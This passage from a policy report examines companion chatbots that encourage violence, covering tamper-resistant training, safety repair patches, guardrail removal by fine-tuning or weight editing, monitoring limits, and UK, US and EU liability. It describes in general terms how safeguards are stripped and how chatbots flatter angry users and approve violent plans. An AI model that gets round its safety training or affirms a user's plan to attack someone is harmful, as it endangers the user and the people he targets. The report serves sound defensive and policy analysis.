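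O'Brien and colleagues suggest a distinction between knowledge and propensities. Scientific facts are precise and appear in a small share of documents, so a developer can find and remove most of those documents. A propensity, such as being rude or going along with harmful requests, doesn't depend on precise knowledge.

Encouraging violence is a propensity in this sense because it needs only ordinary language. A developer who removed every text that urges people on or describes revenge would have very little left to train a companion on, and the model might then fail to recognise a user's threat. Removing terrorist manifestos is more practical and might make a model worse at imitating a particular movement, but a recruiter could supply that material through fine-tuning or the persona's instructions.

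The user also supplies much of the information the chatbot needs. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could still use dangerous information that appeared in the conversation. A person with a grievance tells his companion whom he hates and why, and the companion only has to agree. A companion built on a filtered model would therefore be less able to help him carry out an attack, but could be just as good at encouraging him.

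### Training that resists tampering

Developers can also try to make safety training harder to remove. *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) sorts 15 recent methods into two groups. Some are designed to stop harmful fine-tuning from taking effect. Others let it take effect but are designed to make the model lose its general abilities at the same time, which would leave the attacker with a useless model.

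The developers of such methods often report that a model withstood thousands of harmful examples or more. Casper and colleagues report that in tests by anyone else, the best result is only several hundred steps of fine-tuning. Zloczower and colleagues tested six of the methods on four models, and all 72 of their attacks left the model more harmful than it was at release. One method kept harmfulness very low on one model, but before any attack it had already reduced that model's average accuracy on four standard tests from 66.4 percent to 42.5 percent.

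Developers are at a disadvantage because they must choose a defence before releasing a model, while attackers can study the released model for as long as they like. Casper and colleagues conclude that enough fine-tuning can undo any model's safeguards, and that the practical aim is to make removing them sufficiently difficult.

Defences against direct editing of the weights have made more progress. In *INSEP*, Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained models to keep refusing harmful requests while making the internal signal that such editing targets harder to isolate. They compared this defence with six others on eight models of up to 14 billion parameters. Their score, which has a maximum of 1, combines low harmfulness after an attack, sensible answers and retained knowledge. The new defence came first on every model and averaged 0.80, compared with 0.56 for the next best defence and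 0.47 for undefended models. Each of the other six did worse than no defence on at least one model.

The JPMorgan Chase team that invented the defence also ran this comparison. The team did not test harmful fine-tuning, which an attacker could use instead, and says the defence makes attacks harder but not impossible.

The comparison also shows that a broken model can look safe. Truong (2026), in *Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases*, reported that an earlier defence lowered one model's general knowledge score by less than half a percentage point. When Brugere and colleagues applied it to a different, smaller model, that model gave almost no harmful answers, but only 17 percent of its replies addressed the question. A test of harmfulness alone would have ranked it near the top. Brugere and colleagues were testing a rival's work, so someone else should repeat the comparison.

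Researchers at Apple have tried to make all fine-tuning harder. In *Locking Pretrained Weights via Deep Low-Rank Residual Distillation*, Sakamoto, Ablin and colleagues (2026) replaced parts of a model with equivalents that need about the same resources to run but much more memory and time to train. An attacker can't avoid the extra memory and time by disguising training examples as harmless, but a hospital that wants to adapt the model to its own records needs them too.

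Sakamoto and colleagues also recognise that one group could pay to recover an unlocked model and then share it with everyone else. This problem affects every defence built into a model's weights. A recruiter doesn't have to remove the defence himself if a skilled hobbyist has already published a copy without it, so the defence has to stop the most capable person who wants to remove it.

Tamper resistance also doesn't address personas. *The Assistant Axis* found that written instructions alone can make a model with intact safety training give mostly harmful answers.

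### Repairing a model that has lost its safety

A company that builds a companion on a model someone else fine-tuned may not know whether its safety training survived. Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, offer a repair that doesn't require the company to train anything. They compute a small patch from the original chat model, which still has its safety training, and add it to models that others have derived from it.

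The patch was tested with more than 12,000 prompts covering harmful requests, hacking, unnecessary refusals and general ability. Models derived from a small version of Llama had lost an average of 4.9 points on safety. The patch raised their safety scores by 8.5 points, putting them above the original. Across all four measures, it recovered about 55 percent of what the models had lost. With a small Qwen model, it recovered 36 percent, and safety and usefulness conflicted more sharply.

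This could help a careless company whose fine-tuning made a companion affectionate but accidentally weakened its refusals. Han and Takahashi measured harmful compliance, not encouragement, so the repaired companion may be just as agreeable as before. The company should also check how it responds to an angry user over a long conversation.

The patch doesn't stop someone who wants a model without safeguards, because they can leave it off or detach it. Han and Takahashi don't claim that it withstands a determined attacker. Hossain and colleagues argue more generally that repairs depend on central control over the model, which the developer of an open-weight model gives up at release.

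### Repositories, app stores and inference providers

Model repositories can restrict access to models trained specifically for harmful purposes, according to the *International AI Safety Report*, as cited in an NPR report republished by WYSU. A companion trained to praise attacks would clearly qualify for restriction if its maker described it honestly. A model that has only had its guardrails removed is harder to judge, because it has legitimate uses and its maker may not say what it is for.

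Enforcement has been patchy so far. The site hosting GPT-4chan blocked access to it in 2022, but people can still find thousands of models stripped of their guardrails on public repositories. Casper and colleagues report that platforms struggle to identify and remove models that break their rules. Better tracing could help, since researchers have developed ways to work out from a model's weights which models it was derived from, even if someone has renamed it.

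In Sokhansanj's survey, models from a small share of the accounts received most of the downloads, so a repository could make stripped models much less convenient to get by acting against those accounts. This might deter a curious teenager, but it would do little to stop a recruiter, who needs only one copy. Supporters of unrestricted models are also already preparing for takedowns. The developer interviewed by NPR, for example, is working to keep his guardrail-removal tool available even if platforms remove the models people make with it.

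App stores have more influence over a companion's audience, because most people get their phone apps from Apple or Google. Google removed Gab's app in 2017 for breaking its rules on hate speech, and Apple also refused to carry it. These decisions made Gab harder to reach but didn't stop it from operating on the web and later launching its chatbot, Arya. A companion that runs as a bot inside a messaging app can avoid this barrier, because the stores review the messaging app and not every bot on it.

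Google also requires apps that generate content with AI to let users report offensive output. Reporting helps when a companion's output shocks the user, but a user whose companion has just approved his violent plan has no reason to report it.

Inference providers are better placed to notice a recruiter's companion. If the companion depends on written instructions, its maker normally has to send them to the provider with the conversation, so even a small sample of requests could show that the instructions call for violence. If the maker has trained the character into the model, the provider would have to check the replies instead. Adam Hadley of Tech Against Terrorism wants providers to make proportionate checks on customers who run stripped models at scale. These checks would affect a recruiter with thousands of users much more than someone with a private copy.

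Some providers weaken voluntary rules by advertising their lack of restrictions. A recruiter can use one of them, or rent computers and run the model himself, but each move takes time and may leave a payment record. Voluntary rules can therefore make a large service harder to run, but they depend on companies willing to lose customers.

### Monitoring, crisis responses and age checks

A company that runs its own companion can read conversations, change the model and close accounts. OpenAI's report to the FBI about the Florida analyst shows that monitoring can alert the police to a threat. The Tumbler Ridge case shows that detection isn't enough, because OpenAI flagged the future attacker's account but didn't tell the police.

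Such decisions are difficult because nearly everyone a monitoring system flags is harmless. In the earlier invented example, 20 of 50 million users discuss a grievance with the chatbot and attack somebody in a given year. A monitor that catches 18 of them and wrongly flags one user in a thousand will also flag about 50,000 people who never attack anybody. Staff would have to examine nearly 2,800 accounts for each attacker the monitor caught. Reporting every flagged user would overwhelm the police and discourage users from confiding in the chatbot. Reporting only explicit plans would miss people who don't announce theirs.

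Monitoring also has to follow a conversation over time. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards can become less reliable in long exchanges, which companion chatbots encourage. A filter that checks one message at a time may pass a sympathetic reply even if it is the hundredth in a row to confirm the same suspicion.

Crisis responses are usually a helpline number and advice to seek help. They mainly address suicide, and a man who is furious with his former employer may not think he is in a crisis. The companion might help him more by questioning whether the employer meant to harm him, encouraging him to wait and suggesting a particular person he could call. It could do this without ending the conversation, which matters if he has nobody else to talk to that night.

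Age checks protect only minors. In November 2025 Character.AI stopped allowing under-18s to have open-ended conversations with its characters, which should reduce their exposure if the checks work. But Jaswant Singh Chail was 19 and Stein-Erik Soelberg was 56, so a minimum age of 18 would not have excluded either of them. Stricter checks also require adults to give a company more personal information, and may push some of them towards services that ask for none.

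All these measures work only within the company's own service. They could prevent many of the harms that a careless company's product might cause, but they can't detect or interrupt a conversation with a model running on somebody's own computer.

### Whether to release the weights at all

A developer could avoid much of this problem by keeping its models closed, but this would remove the benefits of open ones. Casper and colleagues point out that the release of DeepSeek's R1 let independent researchers study the safety of a model close to the best available. Much of the research on companions with altered characters also depended on open weights, because outsiders needed to change a model and examine its internal activity. If only developers could do this, the public would have to rely on what developers chose to publish.

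Open-weight models can also protect privacy. A therapist can use one without sending patient notes to a technology company, and a person with frightening thoughts can write about them without worrying about who will read them. The same privacy would hide someone planning an attack, and no technical setting can withhold it only from that person.

Open weights also make people less dependent on a few companies, which can raise their prices, withdraw a model or decide that a subject is unacceptable. The developer interviewed by NPR goes further, fearing that if only the powerful have unrestricted models, this "will lock in power structures forever". He is right that a ban on publishing such models would not bind everyone equally, since a large company or government could still make its own.

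His argument supports open weights, and even models that answer every question, much better than it supports a companion that urges people to attack somebody. Hosting that companion in a repository doesn't make anyone more independent of large companies. His comparison between AI and a search engine also fits it poorly, since a search engine doesn't tell a lonely user that it loves him and that his plan is wise. In practice, though, anyone with the unrestricted model can produce the companion by adding a persona.

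Hadley also values open models and wants developers to keep releasing them. He proposes that before releasing a model, developers try to remove its guardrails and publish the results. If the guardrails come off easily and the model is highly capable, he thinks the developer may have to restrict or cancel the release. Casper and colleagues wrote in March 2026 that gpt-oss was the only leading open-weight model whose developer had reported fine-tuning it for harm before release.

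Developers can also release a model in stages, first through their own service and then to a limited group, before they publish the weights. This gives them time to notice problems, such as a model flattering angry users, and correct them while they still can. Staged release doesn't prevent people from tampering with the model once the weights are public.

Tamper testing would be most useful for models that could help with weapons or hacking, because the result could change whether developers release them. For encouragement of violence, the result is partly predictable, since every model Hossain and colleagues tested had a serious weakness. Withholding a new model also wouldn't remove the small models already on people's computers, which are good enough to flatter users. The test would be more informative if developers also recorded whether the altered model approves of a user's violent plans,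 and published that result with the compliance rate.

### Support for people at risk

Some help doesn't depend on controlling any model. Doctors can treat psychosis and depression, schools and employers can assess threats, and exit programmes can help people leave extremist movements. They can work with a person whether his companion was supplied by a large company or a recruiter, or runs on his own computer. They can also address problems that began before the chatbot, as Chail's loneliness and plan did.

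Referral services can fail too. The UK's Prevent programme, which takes referrals about people who may be turning to terrorism, received three about Axel Rudakubana before he murdered three girls in Southport in 2024. It closed the case each time, and an official review found that staff had paid too much attention to his lack of a clear ideology. Someone who uses a companion chatbot might be just as hard to classify if his grievance is personal and the chatbot has only agreed with it.

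Somebody also has to notice that he needs help. If a relative hears that he feels only a chatbot understands him, they could ask what it has been saying about other people, and contact a doctor or the police if it has been discussing an attack. But the person most at risk from a private companion may have no such relative, or may have come to suspect the relative he lives with.

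## Who can be held responsible in law

A court can punish the maker of a chatbot or order them to pay compensation, but neither the court nor the maker can switch off a copy on somebody's home computer. How easily a court can hold the maker responsible varies across three test cases: an anonymous hobbyist who releases a model with its guardrails removed, a company that sells an unfiltered companion, and an extremist who builds a chatbot to recruit attackers. In the UK, the US and the EU, the company is the easiest to hold responsible and the hobbyist is probably the hardest. The extremist's liability can depend on whether his chatbot gives instructions or only encouragement.

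### A private conversation under UK terrorism law

In his July 2025 report, Hall writes that a chatbot that radicalised somebody could not be guilty of a crime, because criminal law requires a responsible human. For the same reason, a person can't conspire with a chatbot or commit an offence by urging it to support terrorism.

The user probably commits no offence by talking to the chatbot either. The UK's main offences for terrorist propaganda cover publishing a statement that encourages terrorism, circulating terrorist publications, and inviting support for a banned organisation. The user's messages go only to a machine and the replies go only to him, so nobody has published anything to another person. Hall concludes that terrorism law does not restrict such a conversation unless the user starts preparing an attack or possesses instructions for one.

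This also protects the chatbot's maker, who hasn't published the chatbot's statements and doesn't know in advance what they will be. The Serious Crime Act 2007 makes it an offence to encourage or assist someone else's crime, even if that crime never happens. But if the user commits no terrorism offence by having the conversation, the maker hasn't assisted one. By Hall's reasoning, this is true even if the maker designed the chatbot specifically to radicalise lone individuals.

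If a chatbot posts where other people can read it, its words may count as published. Prosecutors would still have trouble proving that the person who prompted it knew what it was going to write.

The maker might be liable under ordinary criminal law. Soliciting murder has been a statutory offence since 1861, and the 2007 Act covers encouragement of any crime. A prosecutor could argue that supplying a chatbot designed to make people kill encourages them to kill. However, as Hall points out, the 2007 Act mainly covers direct encouragement. Here a program writes the words later, perhaps for a user unknown to the maker, so a court would have to decide whether the maker's encouragement was direct enough.

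### Why instructions are treated differently

UK law on helping attackers is much broader. Under section 5 of the Terrorism Act 2006, a person who intends to assist terrorism commits an offence by doing anything to prepare for it. Someone who built a model to help others plan attacks would therefore probably be guilty before anyone used it.

Another offence, under section 58 of the Terrorism Act 2000, covers possession of information that is useful to a terrorist by its very nature. It doesn't require an intention to commit an attack. Hall sees no reason why a model specially adapted to provide attack plans shouldn't count as such information, even though a user has to question it to get the details. He thinks it might be hard to prove that somebody who only used the model through a website possessed all of it. Possession should be easier to prove with a downloaded model, since the whole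 file is on the defendant's computer.

An extremist who trains a chatbot to explain how to attack a crowd has probably committed a serious offence. But one who trains a chatbot to persuade lonely people to carry out such an attack, without explaining how, may have committed no offence under terrorism law, even though the chatbot could lead someone to decide to attack.

These offences probably don't cover a general-purpose model with its guardrails removed either. It will answer questions about attacks, but it will also answer questions about medicine or write a crime novel, so it isn't designed for terrorists. Hall considers removing guardrails too remote from any attack to justify liability for terrorism, unless somebody does it specifically to produce terrorist content.

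### An offence modelled on hacking tools

The Computer Misuse Act 1990 avoids the need to connect a maker with a particular user. Section 3A makes it an offence to make, adapt, supply or offer to supply a program intending that somebody will use it for hacking, so the maker can be guilty before the program has reached anyone. Fraud law contains a similar offence. Hall thinks Parliament should take this approach if it wants to act against terrorist chatbots.

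A terrorist chatbot is hard to define. Parliament could adapt the hacking offence directly, so that a maker would be guilty if he intended the program to generate statements encouraging terrorism or supporting a banned organisation. Hall rejects this as too broad because it would cover a satirist experimenting with a chatbot. It might also cover the developer of an ordinary model, because English law can treat a result as intended if the person knew it was virtually certain. A developer with millions of users can be virtually certain that some of them will generate terrorist content, and Hall observes that the same is true of the developer of a word processor.

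He finds it more acceptable to limit the offence to people who supply a program knowing it was designed to generate such statements. But he foresees "immense difficulties" in proving it, because the law covers only a small part of what most people would call terrorist propaganda. It often excludes pictures of atrocities, for example, and material that only makes people sympathise with terrorists' aims.

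Hall would therefore aim the offence at programs specifically designed to stir up hatred based on race, religion or sexuality. He thinks this would cover most terrorist propaganda. It would also avoid labelling too many people as terrorists, a term he wants to reserve for those who need special supervision.

This would make prosecution easier, since a persona's written instructions might well show that its maker wanted it to promote hatred of Jews or Muslims. But it would leave out a good deal of violence, because a chatbot can urge people to kill politicians, business executives or schoolchildren, or promote violence against women, without stirring up hatred on any of these grounds. In *The Terrorism Acts in 2024*, Hall (2026) himself lists personal grievances and violence for its own sake among the features of recent terrorism. The offence might not cover the nihilistic extremists Kye Allen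 describes, who might be the first to build a terrorist chatbot.

Hall also opposes widening section 5 to cover preparations for encouraging terrorism. Section 5 covers almost any conduct, so the change would produce absurd results. He is reluctant to make people liable as terrorists for failing to prevent misuse, and doubts that a programmer currently has any general duty to prevent it.

### Whether the UK needs a new offence

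Hall knew of no chatbot designed for terrorist radicalisation, so he saw little evidence of an existing problem for new laws to solve. The makers of such a chatbot might be abroad or impossible to identify. If the police did find a terrorist bot farm in the UK, he thought the people running it would probably be guilty of other terrorism offences.

A new offence could also lead programmers to leave the UK or avoid useful research, for fear of being prosecuted as terrorists. Hall gives the example of Darren Osborne, who became obsessed with a BBC documentary about grooming gangs before he murdered a worshipper near a London mosque in 2017. The BBC had no legal duty to consider that a viewer might react that way, and giving chatbot makers such a duty under terrorism law would be a large step.

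One argument for a new offence is that the internet changed terrorism years before Parliament passed laws to deal with it. Hall thinks an offence could also signal to technology companies that terrorist chatbots shouldn't be available to the public, even if prosecutions were rare. A narrow offence seems justifiable on this basis, but mainly as preparation. It would probably do little against a maker the police can't identify.

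### What the government and Parliament did

The Home Secretary replied in December 2025 in *Response to the 2023 annual report* (Mahmood, 2025). She noted Hall's conclusion that existing law generally covers AI intended for terrorist purposes, but recognised practical problems in applying it to developers and data engineers. She agreed to include his recommendation in the government's wider plans for AI legislation. Hall said in April 2026 that the government had agreed to look at whether to consider a law against stirring up racial hatred that would apply to people who make and distribute specially trained terrorist chatbots.

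Baroness Kidron, an independent member of the House of Lords who campaigns on children's online safety, proposed a clause for the Crime and Policing Bill in March. The clause, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2026), would have made it an offence to create or supply a chatbot that produces language promoting terrorism or real-world violence, or that provides tactics or targets. Failing to assess these risks would also have been an offence. The maximum sentence would have been five years in prison.

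Kidron's clause would have filled the gap that Hall identified. It covered private conversations and did not require the violence to have a political or religious motive. But it was much broader than anything Hall recommended. It did not mention the maker's intention, so the developer of a general chatbot might have been prosecuted over a few bad replies.

According to the House of Commons Library (2026), the Lords agreed to new offences for people who create or provide a chatbot that can make illegal content. The government wanted to regulate chatbots through the Online Safety Act 2023 instead. On 16 April, the minister, Lord Hanson, said that both sides shared the same objective but disagreed about the most effective and enforceable way to achieve it (Parallel Parliament, *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*, 2026). Kidron replied that the government's plan gave parents and children nowhere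 to go for help. The Lords then voted by 121 to 115 against insisting on her amendments (UK Parliament, *Crime and Policing Bill*, 2026).

The bill became law on 29 April. It created offences of making, adapting, possessing or supplying programs that generate child sexual abuse images or fake intimate images, according to a law firm's summary, Osborne Clarke's *Tandem laws expand UK online safety regime* (2026). The government's factsheet, *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), notes that AI models optimised for child abuse images had not previously been illegal. These offences work much like the hacking-tool offence, so Parliament has accepted this approach for some AI models. The approach may be easier to apply to images, because a child abuse image is illegal whoever sees it, whereas a violent message may be a threat, a line in a story or an encouragement to kill.

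### The gap in the Online Safety Act

The Online Safety Act requires the services it covers to protect users from illegal content, and Woodhouse (2026) reports in *The Online Safety Act* that the Act should be fully in force by mid-2027. But according to Osborne Clarke, a chatbot is outside the Act if its users can't interact with each other, it doesn't search multiple websites or databases, and it doesn't generate pornography. Many companion chatbots could meet all three conditions.

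The Crime and Policing Act gives ministers the power to close this gap, but they had not used it as of December 2026. On 8 December the government opened a consultation on which services to include and what to require of them (Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots* (2026)). The consultation closes on 26 January 2027, and the regulations are due later that year. Ofcom, the regulator, could then fine a company up to £18 million or 10 percent of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

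Even then, the law might not cover a companion that encourages terrorism in private. The Online Safety Act's definition of terrorism content depends on existing terrorism offences, and Hall warned that it could fail to deal with AI content if those offences weren't updated. If a chatbot's private message isn't an offence, a company could argue that the message isn't illegal content. Ministers will need to address this in the regulations if they want the duty to cover radicalisation that happens only between a user and a chatbot.

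### Violent speech in the United States

A law like Kidron's would face a serious constitutional challenge in the United States. In *Brandenburg v. Ohio*, a 1969 case about a Ku Klux Klan leader, the Supreme Court held that the government can't punish someone for advocating violence unless the speech is aimed at producing imminent lawless action and is likely to produce it. In *Hess v. Indiana* (1973), the Court held that a protester's words about acting at some indefinite future time didn't meet this test.

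A companion chatbot that encourages a grievance for weeks would rarely meet the imminence requirement. A message telling an angry user to attack somebody that night might be imminent enough, but a prosecutor would still have to connect it to a person who intended the attack, and the chatbot's maker may not have known the message was being written.

American law tends to give less protection to speech that helps someone commit a crime, such as instructions, than to speech that expresses general approval of it. In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* in 1997, a federal appeals court allowed the families of three murder victims to sue the publisher of a manual for contract killers. The publisher had conceded, for the purposes of the case, that it intended criminals to use the book, which few chatbot makers will concede about their products.

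Courts have not settled whether a chatbot's output counts as protected speech. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI after her son's suicide, and in May 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined to rule at that early stage that the chatbot's words were speech. The judge also allowed claims about the app's design to continue. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no higher court ruled on the case.

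### Immunity and product liability

Online companies often rely on Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law that prevents courts from treating a service as the publisher of information someone else provided. A social network is therefore usually not liable for a user's post.

Legal immunity for content made by others is harder to apply to a chatbot, because the company's own model writes the replies. A company could argue that the user supplied the prompt, or that another user wrote the persona's description, but neither of them wrote the reply. Courts have not settled the question. A repository that hosts a model with its guardrails removed probably has a stronger claim to immunity, since somebody else made the model and uploaded it.

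Plaintiffs in product liability suits try to avoid arguments about speech. They claim the company designed its product dangerously, for example by making it too agreeable or failing to check how it responds to violent thoughts in long conversations. This approach fits the evidence about companion chatbots fairly well, because their risk often comes from a pattern of agreement rather than one forbidden sentence.

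The plaintiff still has to prove that the design contributed to the harm. When a user attacks someone else, the company can also argue that the attacker's own decision was the real cause. The success of that argument may depend on what the company could foresee. A company that had flagged the attacker's account, as OpenAI had before the Tumbler Ridge shooting, is in a weaker position than one that had no warning.

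Under a California law that took effect in January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system can't escape liability by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law applies to hobbyists who modify a model as well as to companies. Defendants can still dispute causation and foreseeability.

State governments can sue too. Tech Policy Press reported in October 2026 that eight state attorneys general had sued OpenAI, following a suit by Florida in June. They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They also allege that the chatbot assisted violence and suicide or failed to discourage them. OpenAI says it has built strong protections for young users. A state that sues a company for misleading customers may not need to prove what caused a particular attack.

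The same claim might be harder to bring against a company that openly sells an unfiltered companion, since its customers know what they are getting. But such a company would have more trouble defending its design, because it left out safeguards on purpose. A plaintiff who wins may still get little compensation if the company has no money. Character.AI's bankruptcy shows that this can happen even with a well-known company, and a small app developer could just close.

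### Companion laws in California and New York

New York's law on AI companions took effect on 5 November 2025. Operators must make reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts or self-harm and refer the user to a crisis service. They must also tell users that they aren't talking to a human, at the start and at least every three hours during continued use. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

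California's SB 243 took effect on 1 January 2026. An operator must have a published procedure for preventing its companion from producing content about suicide or self-harm. If a reasonable person might think the companion is human, the operator must make clear that it is artificial. The operator must also give extra protection to users it knows are minors. A person injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

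Neither state therefore lets a company offer a companion with no safeguards. But the required procedures concern harm to the user, not violence against other people. A companion could refer a suicidal user to a helpline, as the law requires, and still tell another user that his former boss deserves to die. The regular reminders that it is a machine probably wouldn't prevent this either.

Legislators could extend the procedures to threats against others. Requiring companion chatbots to discourage violence would raise First Amendment questions, but a duty to detect explicit threats and direct the user to help would be easier to defend.

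### Manipulation and modified models in the European Union

The European Union's AI Act contains a ban that fits a chatbot built to recruit people better than most of the British and American rules do. Since 2 February 2025, nobody may supply or use an AI system that deploys purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort a person's behaviour, if this causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm to the user or another person. The distortion must seriously impair the user's ability to make an informed decision and lead them to do something they otherwise wouldn't have done.

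The ban also applies if the distortion is an effect of the system but not its objective. It covers private conversations, and the authorities can act before an attack happens. A separate ban covers systems that exploit a person's age, disability or social or economic situation. Breaking either ban can lead to a fine of up to €35 million or 7 percent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

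These bans less clearly cover an ordinary companion that is too agreeable. The company could argue that flattery is a product flaw, not a purposefully manipulative technique. Loneliness isn't explicitly among the listed vulnerabilities, although a severe mental illness might count as a disability. A regulator would also have to show that the companion was likely to change what users do, and research so far has measured opinions much better than behaviour.

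The AI Act also puts duties on developers of general-purpose models, such as documenting how they trained them. These duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, someone who modifies a model normally takes on some of these duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

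Removing a model's safety training takes far less computation than this threshold. Training computation is commonly estimated at six operations per parameter per token of training text. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, which Meta trained on about 15 trillion tokens, this gives roughly 7 × 10²³ operations, so the threshold would be about 2.4 × 10²³. *Badllama 3* describes removing safety training for 50 cents, which would take well under a hundred-thousandth of that computation. The rule sensibly spares small businesses that adapt a model for harmless purposes, but it also misses the most worrying kind of modification, which takes far too little computation to trigger it.

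The EU's new product liability directive treats software as a product and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It covers compensation for death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm, but excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, which would normally protect a hobbyist.

### The same three makers in each system

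| Maker | United Kingdom | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbyist who releases a stripped model | Probably no terrorism offence unless he adapted it for terrorism | Little risk of prosecution, but a lawsuit is possible if somebody can identify him | Uses too little computing power to take on a model developer's duties |
| Company that sells an unfiltered companion | Often outside the Online Safety Act until new regulations arrive | Product liability suits, state consumer protection suits and companion laws | Possible breach of the manipulation ban, and liability for defective software |
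| Extremist who builds a recruiter | Clearly exposed if it gives instructions, much less so if it only encourages | Exposed if he solicits a particular crime or supports a designated foreign group | Manipulation ban, as well as national laws against soliciting terrorism |

The hobbyist's best defence is that his connection to an attack is indirect. Several strangers may have altered or repackaged his model before it reached the attacker, and he can say that it has many lawful uses. This defence would be much weaker if he had advertised the model to people planning violence, because the advertisement would be evidence of his intent. The police or a plaintiff would still have to identify him.

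The maker of an unfiltered companion has customers, a bank account and often a registered address, and most of the new rules are aimed at this kind of maker. Of the three legal systems discussed here, the UK's is currently the weakest. The Online Safety Act has a gap, and the main product liability statute dates from 1987 and was written for physical goods, so it is unclear how far it covers software. In the United States, a plaintiff can already sue the company, but few cases about violence have got far enough to show whether such claims can succeed.

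Prosecutors have several indirect ways to charge an extremist who makes a chatbot that encourages violence. EU countries must make it an offence to intentionally solicit another person to commit terrorism. The offence doesn't require publication, but a prosecutor would have to persuade a court that soliciting someone through a chatbot counts. In the United States, supporting a designated foreign terrorist organisation is a crime, but a domestic extremist with no connection to one has more freedom to advocate violence in general terms.

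The UK can also ban the group behind a chatbot. In 2024 it banned the Terrorgram collective, an online network of right-wing extremists, partly because its propaganda encouraged terrorism. Hall calls this use of the power novel, because the group existed entirely online, and notes that the government relied on evidence of a core leadership. Once a group is banned, belonging to it or inviting support for it is an offence, so prosecutors may not need to prove anything about what its chatbot said. But this power doesn't cover an extremist working alone, because he isn't an organisation. If he builds a chatbot that offers only encouragement and shares it privately, the gap that Hall found may still protect him from terrorism law.
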